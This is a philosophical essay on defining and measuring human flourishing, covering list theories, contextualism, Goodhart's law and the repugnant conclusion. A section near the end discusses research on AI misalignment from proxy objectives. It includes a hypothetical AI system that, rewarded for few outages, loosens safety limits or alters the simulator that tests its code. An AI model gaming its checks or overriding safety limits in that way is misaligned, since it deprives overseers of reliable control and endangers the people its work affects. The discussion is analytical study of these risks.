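If the teacher asks how to improve her life, she learns very little from the advice to find meaning, because she could follow it by joining a choir, a church or a revolutionary party. VanderWeele himself notes that a person may have a strong sense of purpose and pursue it by means they know to be morally suspect. That person could still answer 10 on both questions about meaning.

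More specific advice is more useful, but fewer people accept it. VanderWeele names four common pathways to flourishing: family, work, education and religious community. An atheist might accept all five of his ends and still doubt that she should join a congregation. VanderWeele can agree with her, because he treats the pathways as causes of flourishing and doesn't think everyone needs all four.

Finnis's list has the same problem. He explains "religion" so broadly that even an atheist who thinks seriously about the origin of the universe can share in it. More people can then accept the entry, but it excludes fewer lives. Finnis later added marriage, which is much more specific, and many people would call it one form of friendship.

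Even a general list has some content. If close relationships are necessary for flourishing, the watchman is not flourishing fully, whatever he thinks, so the list passes the second test. It helps less with the questions people usually argue about, such as whether two good friends are enough.

People also disagree about which goods the lists leave out. Kristjánsson argues in *Flourishing as the aim of education* that Aristotle's account and current ones are too "flat" because they neglect awe and emotional attachment to ideals beyond oneself. Someone who has never felt awe at the night sky may wonder whether this is a missing good or just a reflection of Kristjánsson's temperament.

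### How much each good counts

Even people who agreed on every item would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose that life A scores 9 in five of the Harvard domains but only 1 in relationships, and life B scores 7 in all six. Three simple methods give these results:

| Method | Life A | Life B | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.67 | 7 | A |
| Geometric mean | about 6.2 | 7 | B |
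| Lowest score | 1 | 7 | B |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained in one domain makes up for a point lost in any other. To find the geometric mean, we multiply the six scores and take the sixth root, so a fall from 2 to 1 in one domain lowers the result as much as a fall from 8 to 4 in another. If only the lowest score counts, no gain in another domain can make up for A's loneliness.

VanderWeele adds up the scores because he sees no clear way to weight the domains, so he would rank A first. He admits that this is not entirely adequate, since money may matter more to people below the poverty line than to people well above it.

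Someone who prefers the arithmetic mean still has to choose weights. Let relationships have weight *w* and let the other five domains share the rest equally. A's score is then 9(1 − *w*) + *w* = 9 − 8*w*, and B's is 7 whatever the weights are. With equal weights, *w* is a sixth, so A comes first. B has the better life if *w* is more than a quarter, that is, if relationships matter more than about 1.7 times as much as each of the other goods, and many people believe they do.

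The list doesn't determine which of these methods or weights to use. Fletcher says his theory makes no claim about the relative importance of its items. They might all count equally, or some might be so important that no life could be good without them. Nussbaum sets a threshold for each capability and holds that having more of one cannot make up for falling short in another. On the scores above, B would pass a threshold of 5 and A would fail it, but both would pass a threshold of 1. The choice of threshold therefore needs a defense, just as the choice of weights does.

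A list without weights can still rank some lives. If one person does better than another in every domain, she is better off whatever the weights. But if scores in the six domains varied independently and there were no ties, the chance that one of two people did better in all six would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. In practice, people who do well in one domain tend to do well in others, so such cases are more common.

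Perhaps some of the remaining pairs have no correct ranking. A list theorist can consistently say so, because A and B may each be better in some respects without either being better overall. But anyone who combines the scores into a single number has to rank them.

### Attempts at agreement

Some philosophers of education have sought agreement on the concept of flourishing, which the Jubilee Centre's *Flourishing as an Educational Aim* (2023) distinguishes from choosing between conceptions of it. In *Formal criteria for the concept of human flourishing*, a conference talk that was later the basis of their 2015 article, Wolbert, de Ruyter and Schinkel (2014) asked what all conceptions must share. They proposed that flourishing is worthwhile in itself and consists in actualising human potential. They added that it concerns a whole life, is a dynamic state and presupposes objective goods.

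These criteria are more demanding than Aristotle's formal conditions. A hedonist can accept that flourishing is worthwhile in itself but has no reason to accept that it consists in actualising human potential, and a desire theorist will reject objective goods. So the criteria exclude some of the main rival theories from the start, but they are too general to settle the disagreements between Finnis and Nussbaum.

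Curren and colleagues aimed at a fuller agreement. The eleven authors include philosophers, psychologists, a sociologist and a schoolteacher, and they represent four approaches: Aristotelian ethics, liberal political philosophy, positive psychology and self-determination theory, according to which everyone needs to experience autonomy, competence and good relationships. After workshops and many drafts, they listed ten points of consensus. They define flourishing as ongoing healthy growth and functioning in which a person fulfils her potential in ways that show admirable qualities and that she finds meaningful, satisfying and enjoyable. They hold that the overall aim of education is to equip students for such a life.

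The definition is a hybrid because it requires both admirable qualities and the person's own satisfaction. It is not plainly circular, but much depends on the word "admirable". The paper's examples of excellence range from moral virtue to cooking, and the range is left open. Without a further standard, we cannot tell whether it includes skill at counting grass.

Curren and colleagues reached agreement partly by leaving disputes aside. They argue that schools can promote well-being without settling whether hedonists, desire theorists or list theorists are right about what it is. Yet one of their ten points is that some things are objectively good or bad for people, which many desire theorists deny. They also gave up Aristotle's claim that a life devoted to intellectual activity is best for everyone.

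The paper is less definite about enjoyment. Its definition includes enjoyment, but its ten points describe flourishing only as "(often) enjoyable". This allows for a life of great accomplishment and little pleasure, which Kristjánsson, one of the eleven authors, has argued may count as flourishing. So the joyless surgeon may be flourishing after all, if she finds her work meaningful and satisfying.

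The problem of weights also remains. Curren and colleagues agree that flourishing implies "some degree of well-roundedness", which seems to count against life A, but they don't say what degree. They suggest that research on psychological needs can help show how much is enough. Researchers might find that people without close relationships rarely do well on measures of well-being, but someone would first have to decide which measures to trust.

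All four approaches are Western, and the paper says that one article could not engage with the many other traditions of thought about well-being. It describes its definition as general enough for different cultures, and recommends that schools ask students, parents and teachers what well-being means to them in their own school and culture.

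## Definitions that hold only within a context

Schools that ask their own students, parents and teachers what well-being means, as Curren and colleagues recommend, will probably get different answers. Contextualists accept this because they think the word has a definite meaning each time someone uses it, and that it is a mistake to look for one definition that covers every use. "Tall" also depends on context but still has meaning. A man of five foot eight is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

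### A standard that shifts

The Cambridge philosopher Anna Alexandrova defended this view of well-being in her book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017). She summarises the argument in *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, on The Brains Blog, where she compares talk of well-being to talk of knowledge. Contextualists about knowledge hold that the standard for knowing something rises with the stakes. A man who wants toothpaste may truly say he knows the chemist is open, but if his child needs insulin, he may have to ring first before he can say so. Alexandrova thinks that people also use different thresholds, and consider different goods, when they judge how well someone is doing in different contexts.

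Suppose the retired teacher had a hip operation two weeks ago. Her surgeon looks at the wound, watches her cross the room and says she is doing well. That evening she tells an old friend that she sleeps badly and dreads being alone in the house, and the friend thinks she is not doing well. An economist comparing pensioners in forty countries would rank her near the top. According to contextualism, all three can be right because each applies a different standard, so the view easily passes the test of consistency.

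Alexandrova considers two other explanations. One is that only the friend is talking about well-being, while the surgeon means health and the economist means living standards. The other is that all three mean the same thing by the word, but well-being takes different forms in different circumstances, as it might for a baby and a dying man. This second explanation does not fit the teacher, whose circumstances are the same in all three verdicts. The first is harder to rule out. If the friend challenged the surgeon, he would probably say "I only meant her hip". He could say that whether he had used a less demanding standard of well-being or had not been talking about well-being at all.

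The choice between contextualism and monism affects which scientific measures of well-being count as valid. *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* describes monism as the view that at most one theory of well-being is true. Some philosophers add that a measure is valid only if it tracks what the true theory describes. If they are right, a hospital questionnaire about pain and mobility does not measure well-being, however useful it is. Alexandrova, as a contextualist, can say that the questionnaire does measure well-being in a hospital.

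### Child well-being

Metapsychology's review of *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* separates this claim about the concept from Alexandrova's further claim that we should not look for one grand theory. She proposes "mid-level" theories instead, each about a particular kind of person in a particular setting. CRASSH's *Anna Alexandrova on measuring well-being and alternatives to technocracy* gives children and palliative care patients as examples. Such a theory specifies what to look for, such as stages in an infant's development or signs of physical discomfort, but it applies to far fewer people than a grand theory would.

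Her own theory of child well-being, which she outlines in The Brains Blog's *What to expect when you are theorising well-being?*, starts from the fact that children are both creatures of their own kind and future adults. A child flourishes to the extent that she both engages with the world in ways appropriate to a child, with curiosity, exploration, spontaneity and emotional security, and develops capacities that prepare her for a successful future.

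On this theory, a nine-year-old girl is not flourishing fully, however well she plays the violin, if her parents make her practise six hours a day and this leaves her no room for spontaneity. Neither is a cheerful boy who explores the woods all day and never learns to read. Some ambitious parents would disagree about the girl, and some romantic ones about the boy, so the definition excludes lives that other people admire.

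It also relies on value words, since "appropriate" and "successful" have the same role as Kraut's "properly". But a narrower subject makes agreement easier. People who argue about the monk and the merchant may well agree about what a four-year-old needs, though they may disagree again when they ask what sort of future she should prepare for.

### Why facts and values are hard to separate

"Well-being" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so a surgeon or an economist cannot choose a standard for it just because that standard is convenient. Alexandrova and Fabian, in *Democratising Measurement*, take their definition of a thick concept from the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Facts guide people in applying the concept, applying it supports conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values determine which things fall under it. For example, a parent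 looks at how her son is behaving, decides that he is not well and concludes that he needs help. Which behaviour counts as a sign that he is not well depends on what is good for a child.

Such a concept is hard to split into a neutral description and a separate value judgement. For "cruel", the description "causes suffering" is too broad, because it includes dentists. "Causes suffering and enjoys it" wrongly includes a boxer who likes landing punches and wrongly excludes an official who starves prisoners through indifference. We can keep correcting the description, but each time we use our sense of what is wrong with cruelty to tell which cases belong. The philosopher John McDowell argued that someone with no feel for the values behind such a concept might be unable to predict how its users would apply it to new cases.

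A neutral description might still exist but be too complicated for anybody to write down. Pekka Väyrynen even denies that these concepts are evaluative in themselves, and thinks people merely convey an evaluation when they use them. But a researcher measuring well-being needs a description she can write down, and she has to use value judgements to find it.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could stay neutral. A vet can report that a dog is anaemic by an agreed definition without saying that anaemia is bad. An economist could likewise define "well-being" as life satisfaction and report the scores. Alexandrova and Fabian accept this for theoretical work far from any application, but they think that a scientist who claims neutrality in work close to policy neglects the responsibility to foresee misuse. They cite research in Britain that found mental illness affected life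 satisfaction more than anything else and recommended talking therapy as the most cost-effective policy. If officials then make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit, the choice of definition has helped to justify coercion.

Researchers could instead make the value judgement themselves and defend it openly. Alexandrova and Fabian object that nobody has an uncontroversial theory of well-being, and that knowledge about well-being is spread among many people. A woman who has lived on benefits knows things about living well on little money that a psychologist does not. Officials may use the definition to make decisions that change her life, so she should have a say in how it is written. Letting her rate her own satisfaction is not enough, because nobody has asked her whether satisfaction is what matters.

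This argument is about who may decide, and it doesn't show that what they decide will be true. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* reaches the opposite conclusion about measurement. It defines a value-laden choice as one that the evidence does not settle and that has morally significant consequences. Choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is not value-laden because it has no such consequences. Whether loneliness should count against thriving is a value-laden choice, but evidence can help settle whether a particular question detects loneliness.

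### Writing a definition with a charity

Alexandrova and Fabian tried their proposal with Turn2us, a British charity that gives grants to people in financial hardship and helps them claim benefits. The charity wanted to know what "thriving" means for these people and how to tell whether its work helped them thrive.

First, about 1,550 people who had used its services answered a survey about what thriving meant to them, how well several academic theories matched their own idea of it, and what others misunderstood about it. Most did not relate to the idea of thriving as satisfying one's desires, and good moods mattered less to them than purpose, freedom from anxiety and satisfaction with life.

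A working group of twelve then took over: four people who had lived with financial hardship, five of the charity's staff and three academics. They interviewed one another, with each member speaking to someone from each of the other two groups. After 23 interviews, the academics sorted the responses into themes, which the rest of the group questioned and revised. The charity's directors commented on the result, and twelve other people with experience of hardship examined it at a workshop, where they mostly asked for changes to the wording. Those who took part because of their experience of hardship received the London living wage for their time.

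Finally, the charity asked its newsletter readers whether they endorsed the report. Only 17 replied, and most of them liked it. Replies from so few people, all willing to study a report, don't show that the original 1,550 would agree.

The group had agreed on a model that Turn2us' *Thriving* (2021) presents as a tree. The roots are material needs, such as food and housing, and the soil is justice, which includes freedom from racism and domestic violence. The trunk and branches are the process of discovering what kind of life suits you. One member, a former sales executive, did not know he loved painting until he tried it in a homeless shelter. The leaves and flowers are the outcomes: good relationships, control over your life, competence, a sense of purpose and being at peace with yourself.

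The outcomes closely resemble Ryff's list, which she drew up decades earlier and independently of Turn2us. The rest of the tree contains what a standard list lacks. The group's members said they needed time to think and plan, someone to speak up for them and access to the welfare system, and they had to overcome the stigma of unemployment. Like the teacher's pension, most of these are causes of a good life rather than constituents of it. A charity has good reason to care about causes, since it can give people money and advice but not friends. But this means that the part of the model most specific to financial hardship does the least to define thriving.

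The group's members also said little about pleasure or happiness. Fabian had already argued in print against defining well-being by moods or life satisfaction, and he later acknowledged that his view might have influenced this result.

### Learning the word from its uses

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave another reason to doubt that every meaningful word needs a definition. He argued that chess, football and patience share no single feature that makes them games, but we learn the word from such examples and can tell that filling in a tax return is not a game.

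Eri Mountbatten-O'Malley, who teaches education at Bath Spa University, applies Wittgenstein's approach to the concept in his book *Human Flourishing* (2024). In the doctoral thesis behind it, also called *Human Flourishing*, he argues that researchers give an everyday word a technical meaning that no longer evaluates anything, but still present it as if it did. For example, a psychologist may decide that everyone who scores above 48 on her questionnaire is flourishing. If she then says that schools ought to help children flourish, parents will agree because they have the ordinary meaning in mind, but they may not care whether their children score above 48.

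Mountbatten-O'Malley thinks there is no finite list of the circumstances in which we might say that someone flourishes. So instead of replacing the technical definition with a better list, he traces how flourishing is connected with being human, acting for oneself, personal growth, happiness and meaning. The same words can also be right on one occasion and wrong on another. For example, "She's flourishing" may accurately describe a girl's first term at a new school but not her life as a whole. Simon Duffy's review of *Human Flourishing*, published on the website of a network to which both men belong, stresses freedom above all. Duffy thinks it impossible to imagine a person truly flourishing without being free, and he criticises social programmes that do not let people set their own goals. In Diplomatic Courier, Mountbatten-O'Malley argues that flourishing is a value behind good teaching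 rather than its aim.

An analysis like this is circular if it explains flourishing by meaning and happiness, and then explains those by flourishing. It can still be useful, since someone can learn a good deal from seeing how "buy", "sell", "price" and "own" fit together, even if none is more basic than the others. It also rules out some uses of the word as misuse, such as calling Anscombe's hungry, friendless man flourishing. But it helps less with the night watchman, because competent speakers hesitate over whether he is flourishing, and a careful description of how they use the word will record that hesitation without resolving it.

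### Whether people with different standards disagree

If the surgeon and the friend apply different standards, they do not contradict each other, just as a man in Leeds who says it is raining does not contradict a man in Cairo who says it is not. This seems right for the surgeon and the friend, but wrong for the monk and the merchant, who think they are arguing about the same thing.

A contextualist can reply that people often share a context. Two parents who ask a court to decide where their son should live are both discussing a child's well-being for the same purpose, so they can disagree about it in the ordinary way. When speakers use different standards, they can argue about which one to use. If the surgeon wants to send the teacher home and her friend objects, they disagree about whether loneliness should count in that decision. They can settle this by asking what the decision is for.

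The monk and the merchant cannot settle their disagreement by specifying a context, because they disagree about what a whole life is for. In Alexandrova's own example of a heart-to-heart with a good friend, people want to know how someone's life is going, all things considered. A monist can say that philosophers had this setting in mind all along and that they still need a theory for it.

### Comparing one group with another

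Suppose a city can fund either nurseries or hospices. The nurseries would raise scores on a scale of child well-being by five points, and the hospices would raise scores on a scale for dying patients by three. Neither theory includes a way to convert points on one scale into points on the other, so the council cannot compare the gains or add them up.

Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their method may not suit national statistics, which need wide consultation and indicators that apply to everyone. In *Our Model of Thriving*, Turn2us says it hopes to extend its model by working through it again with other charities. That could produce a shared vocabulary, since health, income and relationships come up in many such projects. But a definition that suits more groups will be less informative about each, as happened when Finnis stretched "religion" to include thoughtful atheists.

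Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, argues against both Alexandrova's pluralism about theories and her reliance on procedures, and proposes a framework based on capabilities. A common list of capabilities would let the council describe children and dying patients in the same terms, but the council would still have to decide how much each capability matters. As with the Harvard domains, the list does not determine this. The objection therefore counts against using contextualism to set budgets, but general lists only partly avoid it.

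### When a group agrees to too little

If the contented servant and many of her colleagues agreed that thriving means having a kind employer, their definition would reflect the narrow lives they had led.

The Turn2us group knew about this danger. One member said she would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband, and that it took her a long time and a divorce to see her mistake. Her experience may help explain why the model includes justice. The method also brings in staff and academics, who can question what the others take for granted. But this member had already left her husband when she joined. The charity also chose people with the time and temperament for long discussions, and it mostly supports people from professional backgrounds, so the group was unlikely to include anyone as isolated as the servant.

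Suppose the academics had met a group of servants who all agreed that a good life means having a kind employer. The academics would have to either accept this definition or overrule it, and to overrule it they would need a standard for a good life that does not come from the group's agreement. Alexandrova and Fabian could say that the agreement doesn't count unless the servants are free, informed and equal when they reach it. These conditions would exclude many bad agreements, but some servants might meet them, and Sumner's too, and still ask for very little.

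### Whether this is a third answer

Whether contextualism differs from the placeholder view depends on whether the group's agreement is evidence of what thriving is or decides what it is. A jury's verdict is evidence of guilt, and it can be wrong because the defendant either did it or did not. An election decides who wins, because winning just means getting the most votes. If "thriving" means whatever a fair group agrees on, co-production is like an election, and the word is a placeholder with a procedure for filling it. Alexandrova and Fabian partly write as if co-production were like a jury, since they hope that people with different knowledge will describe thriving more accurately together. In that case the group's description can be right or wrong, but the procedure does not tell us what would make it right.

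Such work produces positive definitions rather than placeholders, and within their limited scope they can do better than a general one. The theory of child well-being rules out the violinist's childhood, and the Turn2us tree rules out a life of secure comfort under a violent husband. A critic can test either definition against cases without asking who wrote it. Alexandrova says in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* that a responsible definition has to suit the goals of the project. A charity or a nursery has such goals, but someone who wonders whether to live like the monk or the merchant is still deciding what her goals should be, so the question remains open for her.

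## Why measures of flourishing give absurd results

Critics have objected to nearly every definition so far by showing that it gives an absurd result. Bentham's arithmetic implies that a long enough life as an oyster is better than a human one, a satisfaction theory implies that the contented servant lives well, and a standard based on biological function implies that people should be only moderately honest. Absurd results have at least three sources, so they need not support the sceptic's conclusion that nobody knows what flourishing is. A definition may be wrong about a particular life, a measure may stop tracking flourishing once people try to raise it, or the problem may arise only when somebody adds up many lives.

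### A wrong verdict on one life

The servant's case is the clearest example of a wrong definition, because nobody has tried to raise her score on any measure and there is only one life to judge.

The same case can count against a definition of flourishing or only against a measure of it, depending on what is being claimed. Suppose the retired teacher starts taking a drug that makes her rate her life ten out of ten while she stops eating and ignores her friends. If a psychologist defines flourishing as satisfaction, he has to say that she is flourishing, so his definition is wrong. If he uses satisfaction only as a sign of flourishing, he can say that the drug has made the sign unreliable. People often propose a questionnaire without saying whether it is meant to define flourishing or only to measure it.

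An hour of an oyster's very faint pleasure is plausibly slightly good. If we count it as 1 and an average hour of a rich human life as 1,000, eighty human years are worth 80,000 oyster years, and any longer oyster life counts as better. The absurdity comes from adding up the hours, not from the value given to any one of them. The result still counts against Bentham's definition, because an account of a life going well as a whole has to say how its parts combine.

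### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now know Goodhart's law in a shorter version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

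Suppose a ministry ranks schools by their pupils' average score on a flourishing questionnaire and tells the others to copy the best. Each score reflects how well the pupils are doing plus some random error, so the top schools are partly good and partly lucky. If the true differences and the errors are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, schools that score 10 points above average are really only 5 points above it, on average. This is the regressional form. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it, but it is fairly mild because the top schools are still better than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because a statistician who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

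In the extremal form, a pattern breaks down outside the range in which people observed it. Suppose that, in a survey, pupils who spent more evenings with friends did better, but none spent more than four a week. If a school then arranged for its pupils to spend all seven evenings with friends, they might suffer from never being alone. The pattern breaks down either because the researchers' formula was too simple or because things work differently at the extreme.

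The causal form arises when someone acts on a correlation without understanding its cause. If attentive parents make children both happier and more likely to keep a diary, diary-keeping is a fair sign of flourishing. It stops being one if the ministry hands out diaries, because children without attentive parents will then keep them too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical case from AI. Informative answers tend to be long, so a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

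The adversarial form involves other people with aims of their own. If the ministry pays head teachers according to the scores, they can coach pupils to circle the tens or keep unhappy pupils at home when the scores are collected. According to a popular story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, is the general principle that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more reason people have to corrupt it.

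The ministry could have a perfect definition of flourishing and still run into all four problems if its measurements were imperfect.

An imperfect measure is not always harmful. If every pupil overstated her score by two points, the questionnaire would be wrong about everyone but still rank the schools correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the harm depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

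### Leaving out one good

Measures of flourishing are especially likely to leave something out, because some goods are much easier to count than others. Suppose a town council divides twelve units of effort among health (h), schooling (s) and friendship (f). Each good is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The true value is √h + √s + √f. The council can count recoveries and exam passes but not friendships, so its measure is √h + √s.

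| Effort on health, schooling, friendship | Measure | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10) | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| (2, 2, 8) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The best division is (4, 4, 4), but the measure is highest at (6, 6, 0). If the council moves from the first to the second, it can report a 22% improvement while true value falls by 18%.

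A council that starts by neglecting health and schooling does good by raising the measure, until it reaches (4, 4, 4). After that, raising the measure does harm, but the harm is hard to notice at first, so a short trial could make the policy look harmless. Taking the first two units away from friendship causes a loss of only 0.11, while taking the last one causes a loss of 0.79.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about omitted goods. They imagine a person who cares about several goods and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. They assume that:

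1. More of any good is better for the person, if nothing else changes.
2. Every good uses up limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
3. Each good has a floor below which it cannot fall.
4. The robot's objective never changes, rises with every good it mentions and ignores the others.

If the robot optimises completely and the world settles into a final state, every good left out of its measure ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could raise its score by reducing that good slightly and spending the freed resources on a good that is measured, so it would not have finished optimising.

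Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this theorem does not establish that the final state is bad, since the gains might be worth the loss. Their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value, however low, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. This means no good can rise or fall for ever without making the state impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, complete optimisation brings the person down to any chosen level or below it, provided an omitted good has a low enough floor. The converse also holds, so no weaker condition would guarantee this.

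In the council's case, friendship cannot fall below zero, so true value never falls below 4.9 once the measure is at its maximum. The loss can be unlimited only if some good can become very negative. Friendship might be such a good in real life, since neighbours who stop being friends can become enemies.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, had made a similar argument without mathematics. He imagined a mind that shared nearly all human values but did not mind repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He concluded that a future with everything people value except one thing could be dull and pointless, though he did not claim that every omission would be as bad.

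Whether he is right depends on how goods combine. If the council's goods add up, losing friendship removes 18% of the value. If we instead take the geometric mean of the three amounts of effort, (4, 4, 4) is worth 4 and (6, 6, 0) is worth nothing. Friendship and novelty may well work like this, so that the other goods are worth little without them. Music may not, since few people think that a life without it is worthless. Yudkowsky's example shows that some goods may be indispensable, but it doesn't show how many are.

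### Means, fixed objectives and limited effort

A measure can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies objectives that give a small reward to something useful only as a means. Suppose a woman saves so that she can take a year off to write, and a measure gives 100 points for that year but mistakenly gives 5 points for every year in which she merely keeps her savings. If a year of writing is always followed by 39 years that earn no points, she averages 2.5 points a year by writing and 5 by keeping her savings, so she scores highest if she never writes.

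Harvard's Secure Flourish score is open to this kind of error, because it counts financial security alongside goods that people want for their own sake. The error does little harm when researchers only use the score to describe people, but it could matter a good deal if a government tried to maximize it.

How much would someone have to say about human values to make a fixed objective safe in powerful hands? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower bound for objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about:

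information needed ≥ D / p.

Here *p* is the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* measures how far the required performance exceeds what the agent would achieve by pursuing an objective unrelated to human values. In the simplest model, if one outcome in a hundred is acceptable and the agent must reach an acceptable one at least half the time, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information about what people value.

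The bound depends on the strong assumption that we can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. In fact, anyone who learns that loneliness is bad for the retired teacher has learned something about other people too. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but they still assume that we can learn nothing about one group from another. A definition of flourishing would connect these groups by stating what all good outcomes have in common. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming that there is no short definition, so it cannot be used to show that there is none.

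Even so, their example of an electricity company is realistic. An AI system rewarded for having few outages could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, or alter the simulator that tests its code. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can correct any failure they identify, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective containing very little information can do some good if the agent pursues it only to a limited extent.

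Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much extra evidence helps. Developers often train AI systems on a model of people's preferences, which they fit to comparisons between pairs of answers. Let *M* be the number of comparisons and *K* the limit on how far training may move the system from its starting point. The achievable gain grows roughly as

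√min(log *M*, *K*).

If the evidence is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, which means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. If *K* grows much faster than log *M*, the system risks optimising the errors in the preference model. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but a large AI model supplied the preferences instead of human judges. The experiments therefore tested how a system learns a consistent set of preferences from limited evidence, and human views about the good life may be less consistent.

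### Adding up lives

Suppose we can measure every life perfectly, with no omitted goods and no cheating, on a scale where 0 is the point at which a life stops being worth living. One future contains 10 billion people at level 90, and another contains 1,000 billion people at level 1. Total well-being is 900 billion in the first and 1,000 billion in the second, so if more total well-being is always better, the second future is better.

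Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In general terms, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives are barely worth living. Most people find this hard to believe. The problem doesn't come from how individual lives are rated, because everyone agrees that a life at 90 is much better than a life at 1.

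If "flourishing" describes only individual lives, the conclusion is no objection to any definition of it. But when the word describes a whole future, as in MacAskill's formula, its definition must also include a rule for how the lives combine.

Ranking futures by the average instead of the total also gives absurd results. It puts 90 far above 1, but if everyone alive were in torment at −100, adding people in slightly milder torment at −80 would raise the average. Averaging doesn't always avoid the original problem, either. If 1,000 billion people have already lived at −10, adding 1,000 billion people at 1 raises the average more (to −4.5) than adding 10 billion people at 90 (to about −9.0).

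Another method is to subtract some critical level, such as 5, from the score of each life before adding them up. The small population then scores 850 billion and the large one −4,000 billion. But adding 100 million people at 1 lowers the score by 400 million, while adding a million people in agony at −100 lowers it by only 105 million. It seems much worse to create a million people in agony than 100 million people whose lives are worth living.

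Parfit's *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) defends the idea that some lives are so good that no number of much poorer lives could be better. This fits the original comparison well, but we can get from lives at 90 to lives at 1 in 89 small steps. If a large enough increase in population can make up for each small drop in quality, then a large enough population at 1 is better after all. Parfit needs a step at which no increase in population makes up for a tiny drop in quality, and it is hard to say where that step could be.

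### Principles that cannot all be true

These failures are not just a matter of bad luck with particular formulas. A short proof with the same numbers shows why they keep recurring:

1. Start with 10 billion people at 90. Raise them all to 91 and add 990 billion people at 0.05, whose lives are just worth living. This is better, since it benefits everyone who already existed and adds only lives worth living.
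2. The total is now 959.5 billion. Put all 1,000 billion people at 1 instead. This is better again, since the total and the average are higher and nobody is worse off than anyone else.
3. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
4. So 1,000 billion people at 1 are better than 10 billion people at 90.

To avoid the conclusion, we have to reject one of the first three claims. Someone might reject the first because the change it describes makes the world very unequal, or the second because the change takes so much from the original 10 billion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of impossibility theorems using weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. One condition, which the critical-level method violates, is that adding any number of people with good lives cannot be worse than adding a large number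 of people with very bad lives.

The theorems show that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of these conditions, but not which condition is false. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, say that this problem affects every moral theory on which well-being matters at least when other things are equal, not just utilitarianism. Cowen (1996), in *Learning from the Repugnant Conclusion*, traces it to a more general problem with ranking outcomes by several values that can be traded off against one another. That would help explain why the oyster example raises a similar problem within a single life.

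The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with the puzzle, including giving up the third claim of the proof and accepting the conclusion. Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* in 2021, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agree that an adequate theory of population ethics need not avoid the conclusion, and that the puzzle gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They do not endorse or reject the conclusion itself.

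The signatories disagree about why the conclusion should carry less weight. Some think our intuition about it is unreliable, because nobody can picture 1,000 billion people and because we may imagine a life at 1 as miserable. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a definite meaning outside a particular context. Some had defended the repugnant conclusion for years, so their support for the statement is unsurprising. The statement's main point is still a good one, that every available theory has some implausible consequence, so one is not enough to refute a theory. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) adds that the puzzle makes little difference to policy, since no government can choose between populations like these.

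### Whether recognising errors is enough

Anyone who finds the council's final division absurd must already know that friendship matters. If "flourishing" ruled nothing out, no measure of it could be wrong, and nobody would have grounds to object to the results for the servant or the oyster. On this view, absurd results are evidence that the word has content. Similarly, an English speaker who can hear that "she happy is" is wrong knows something about English, even if she can't state the rule.

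The sceptic can accept all of this and reply that recognising errors is not the same as having a definition. We can reject the council's measure because it ignores friendship, without thinking about flourishing, much as Scanlon's music lover doesn't need to think about her well-being as a whole. Our objections also come one at a time and leave a great deal open. For example, someone who is certain that a balanced life is better than a lonely but otherwise excellent one has set a minimum weight for relationships, but not an exact one.

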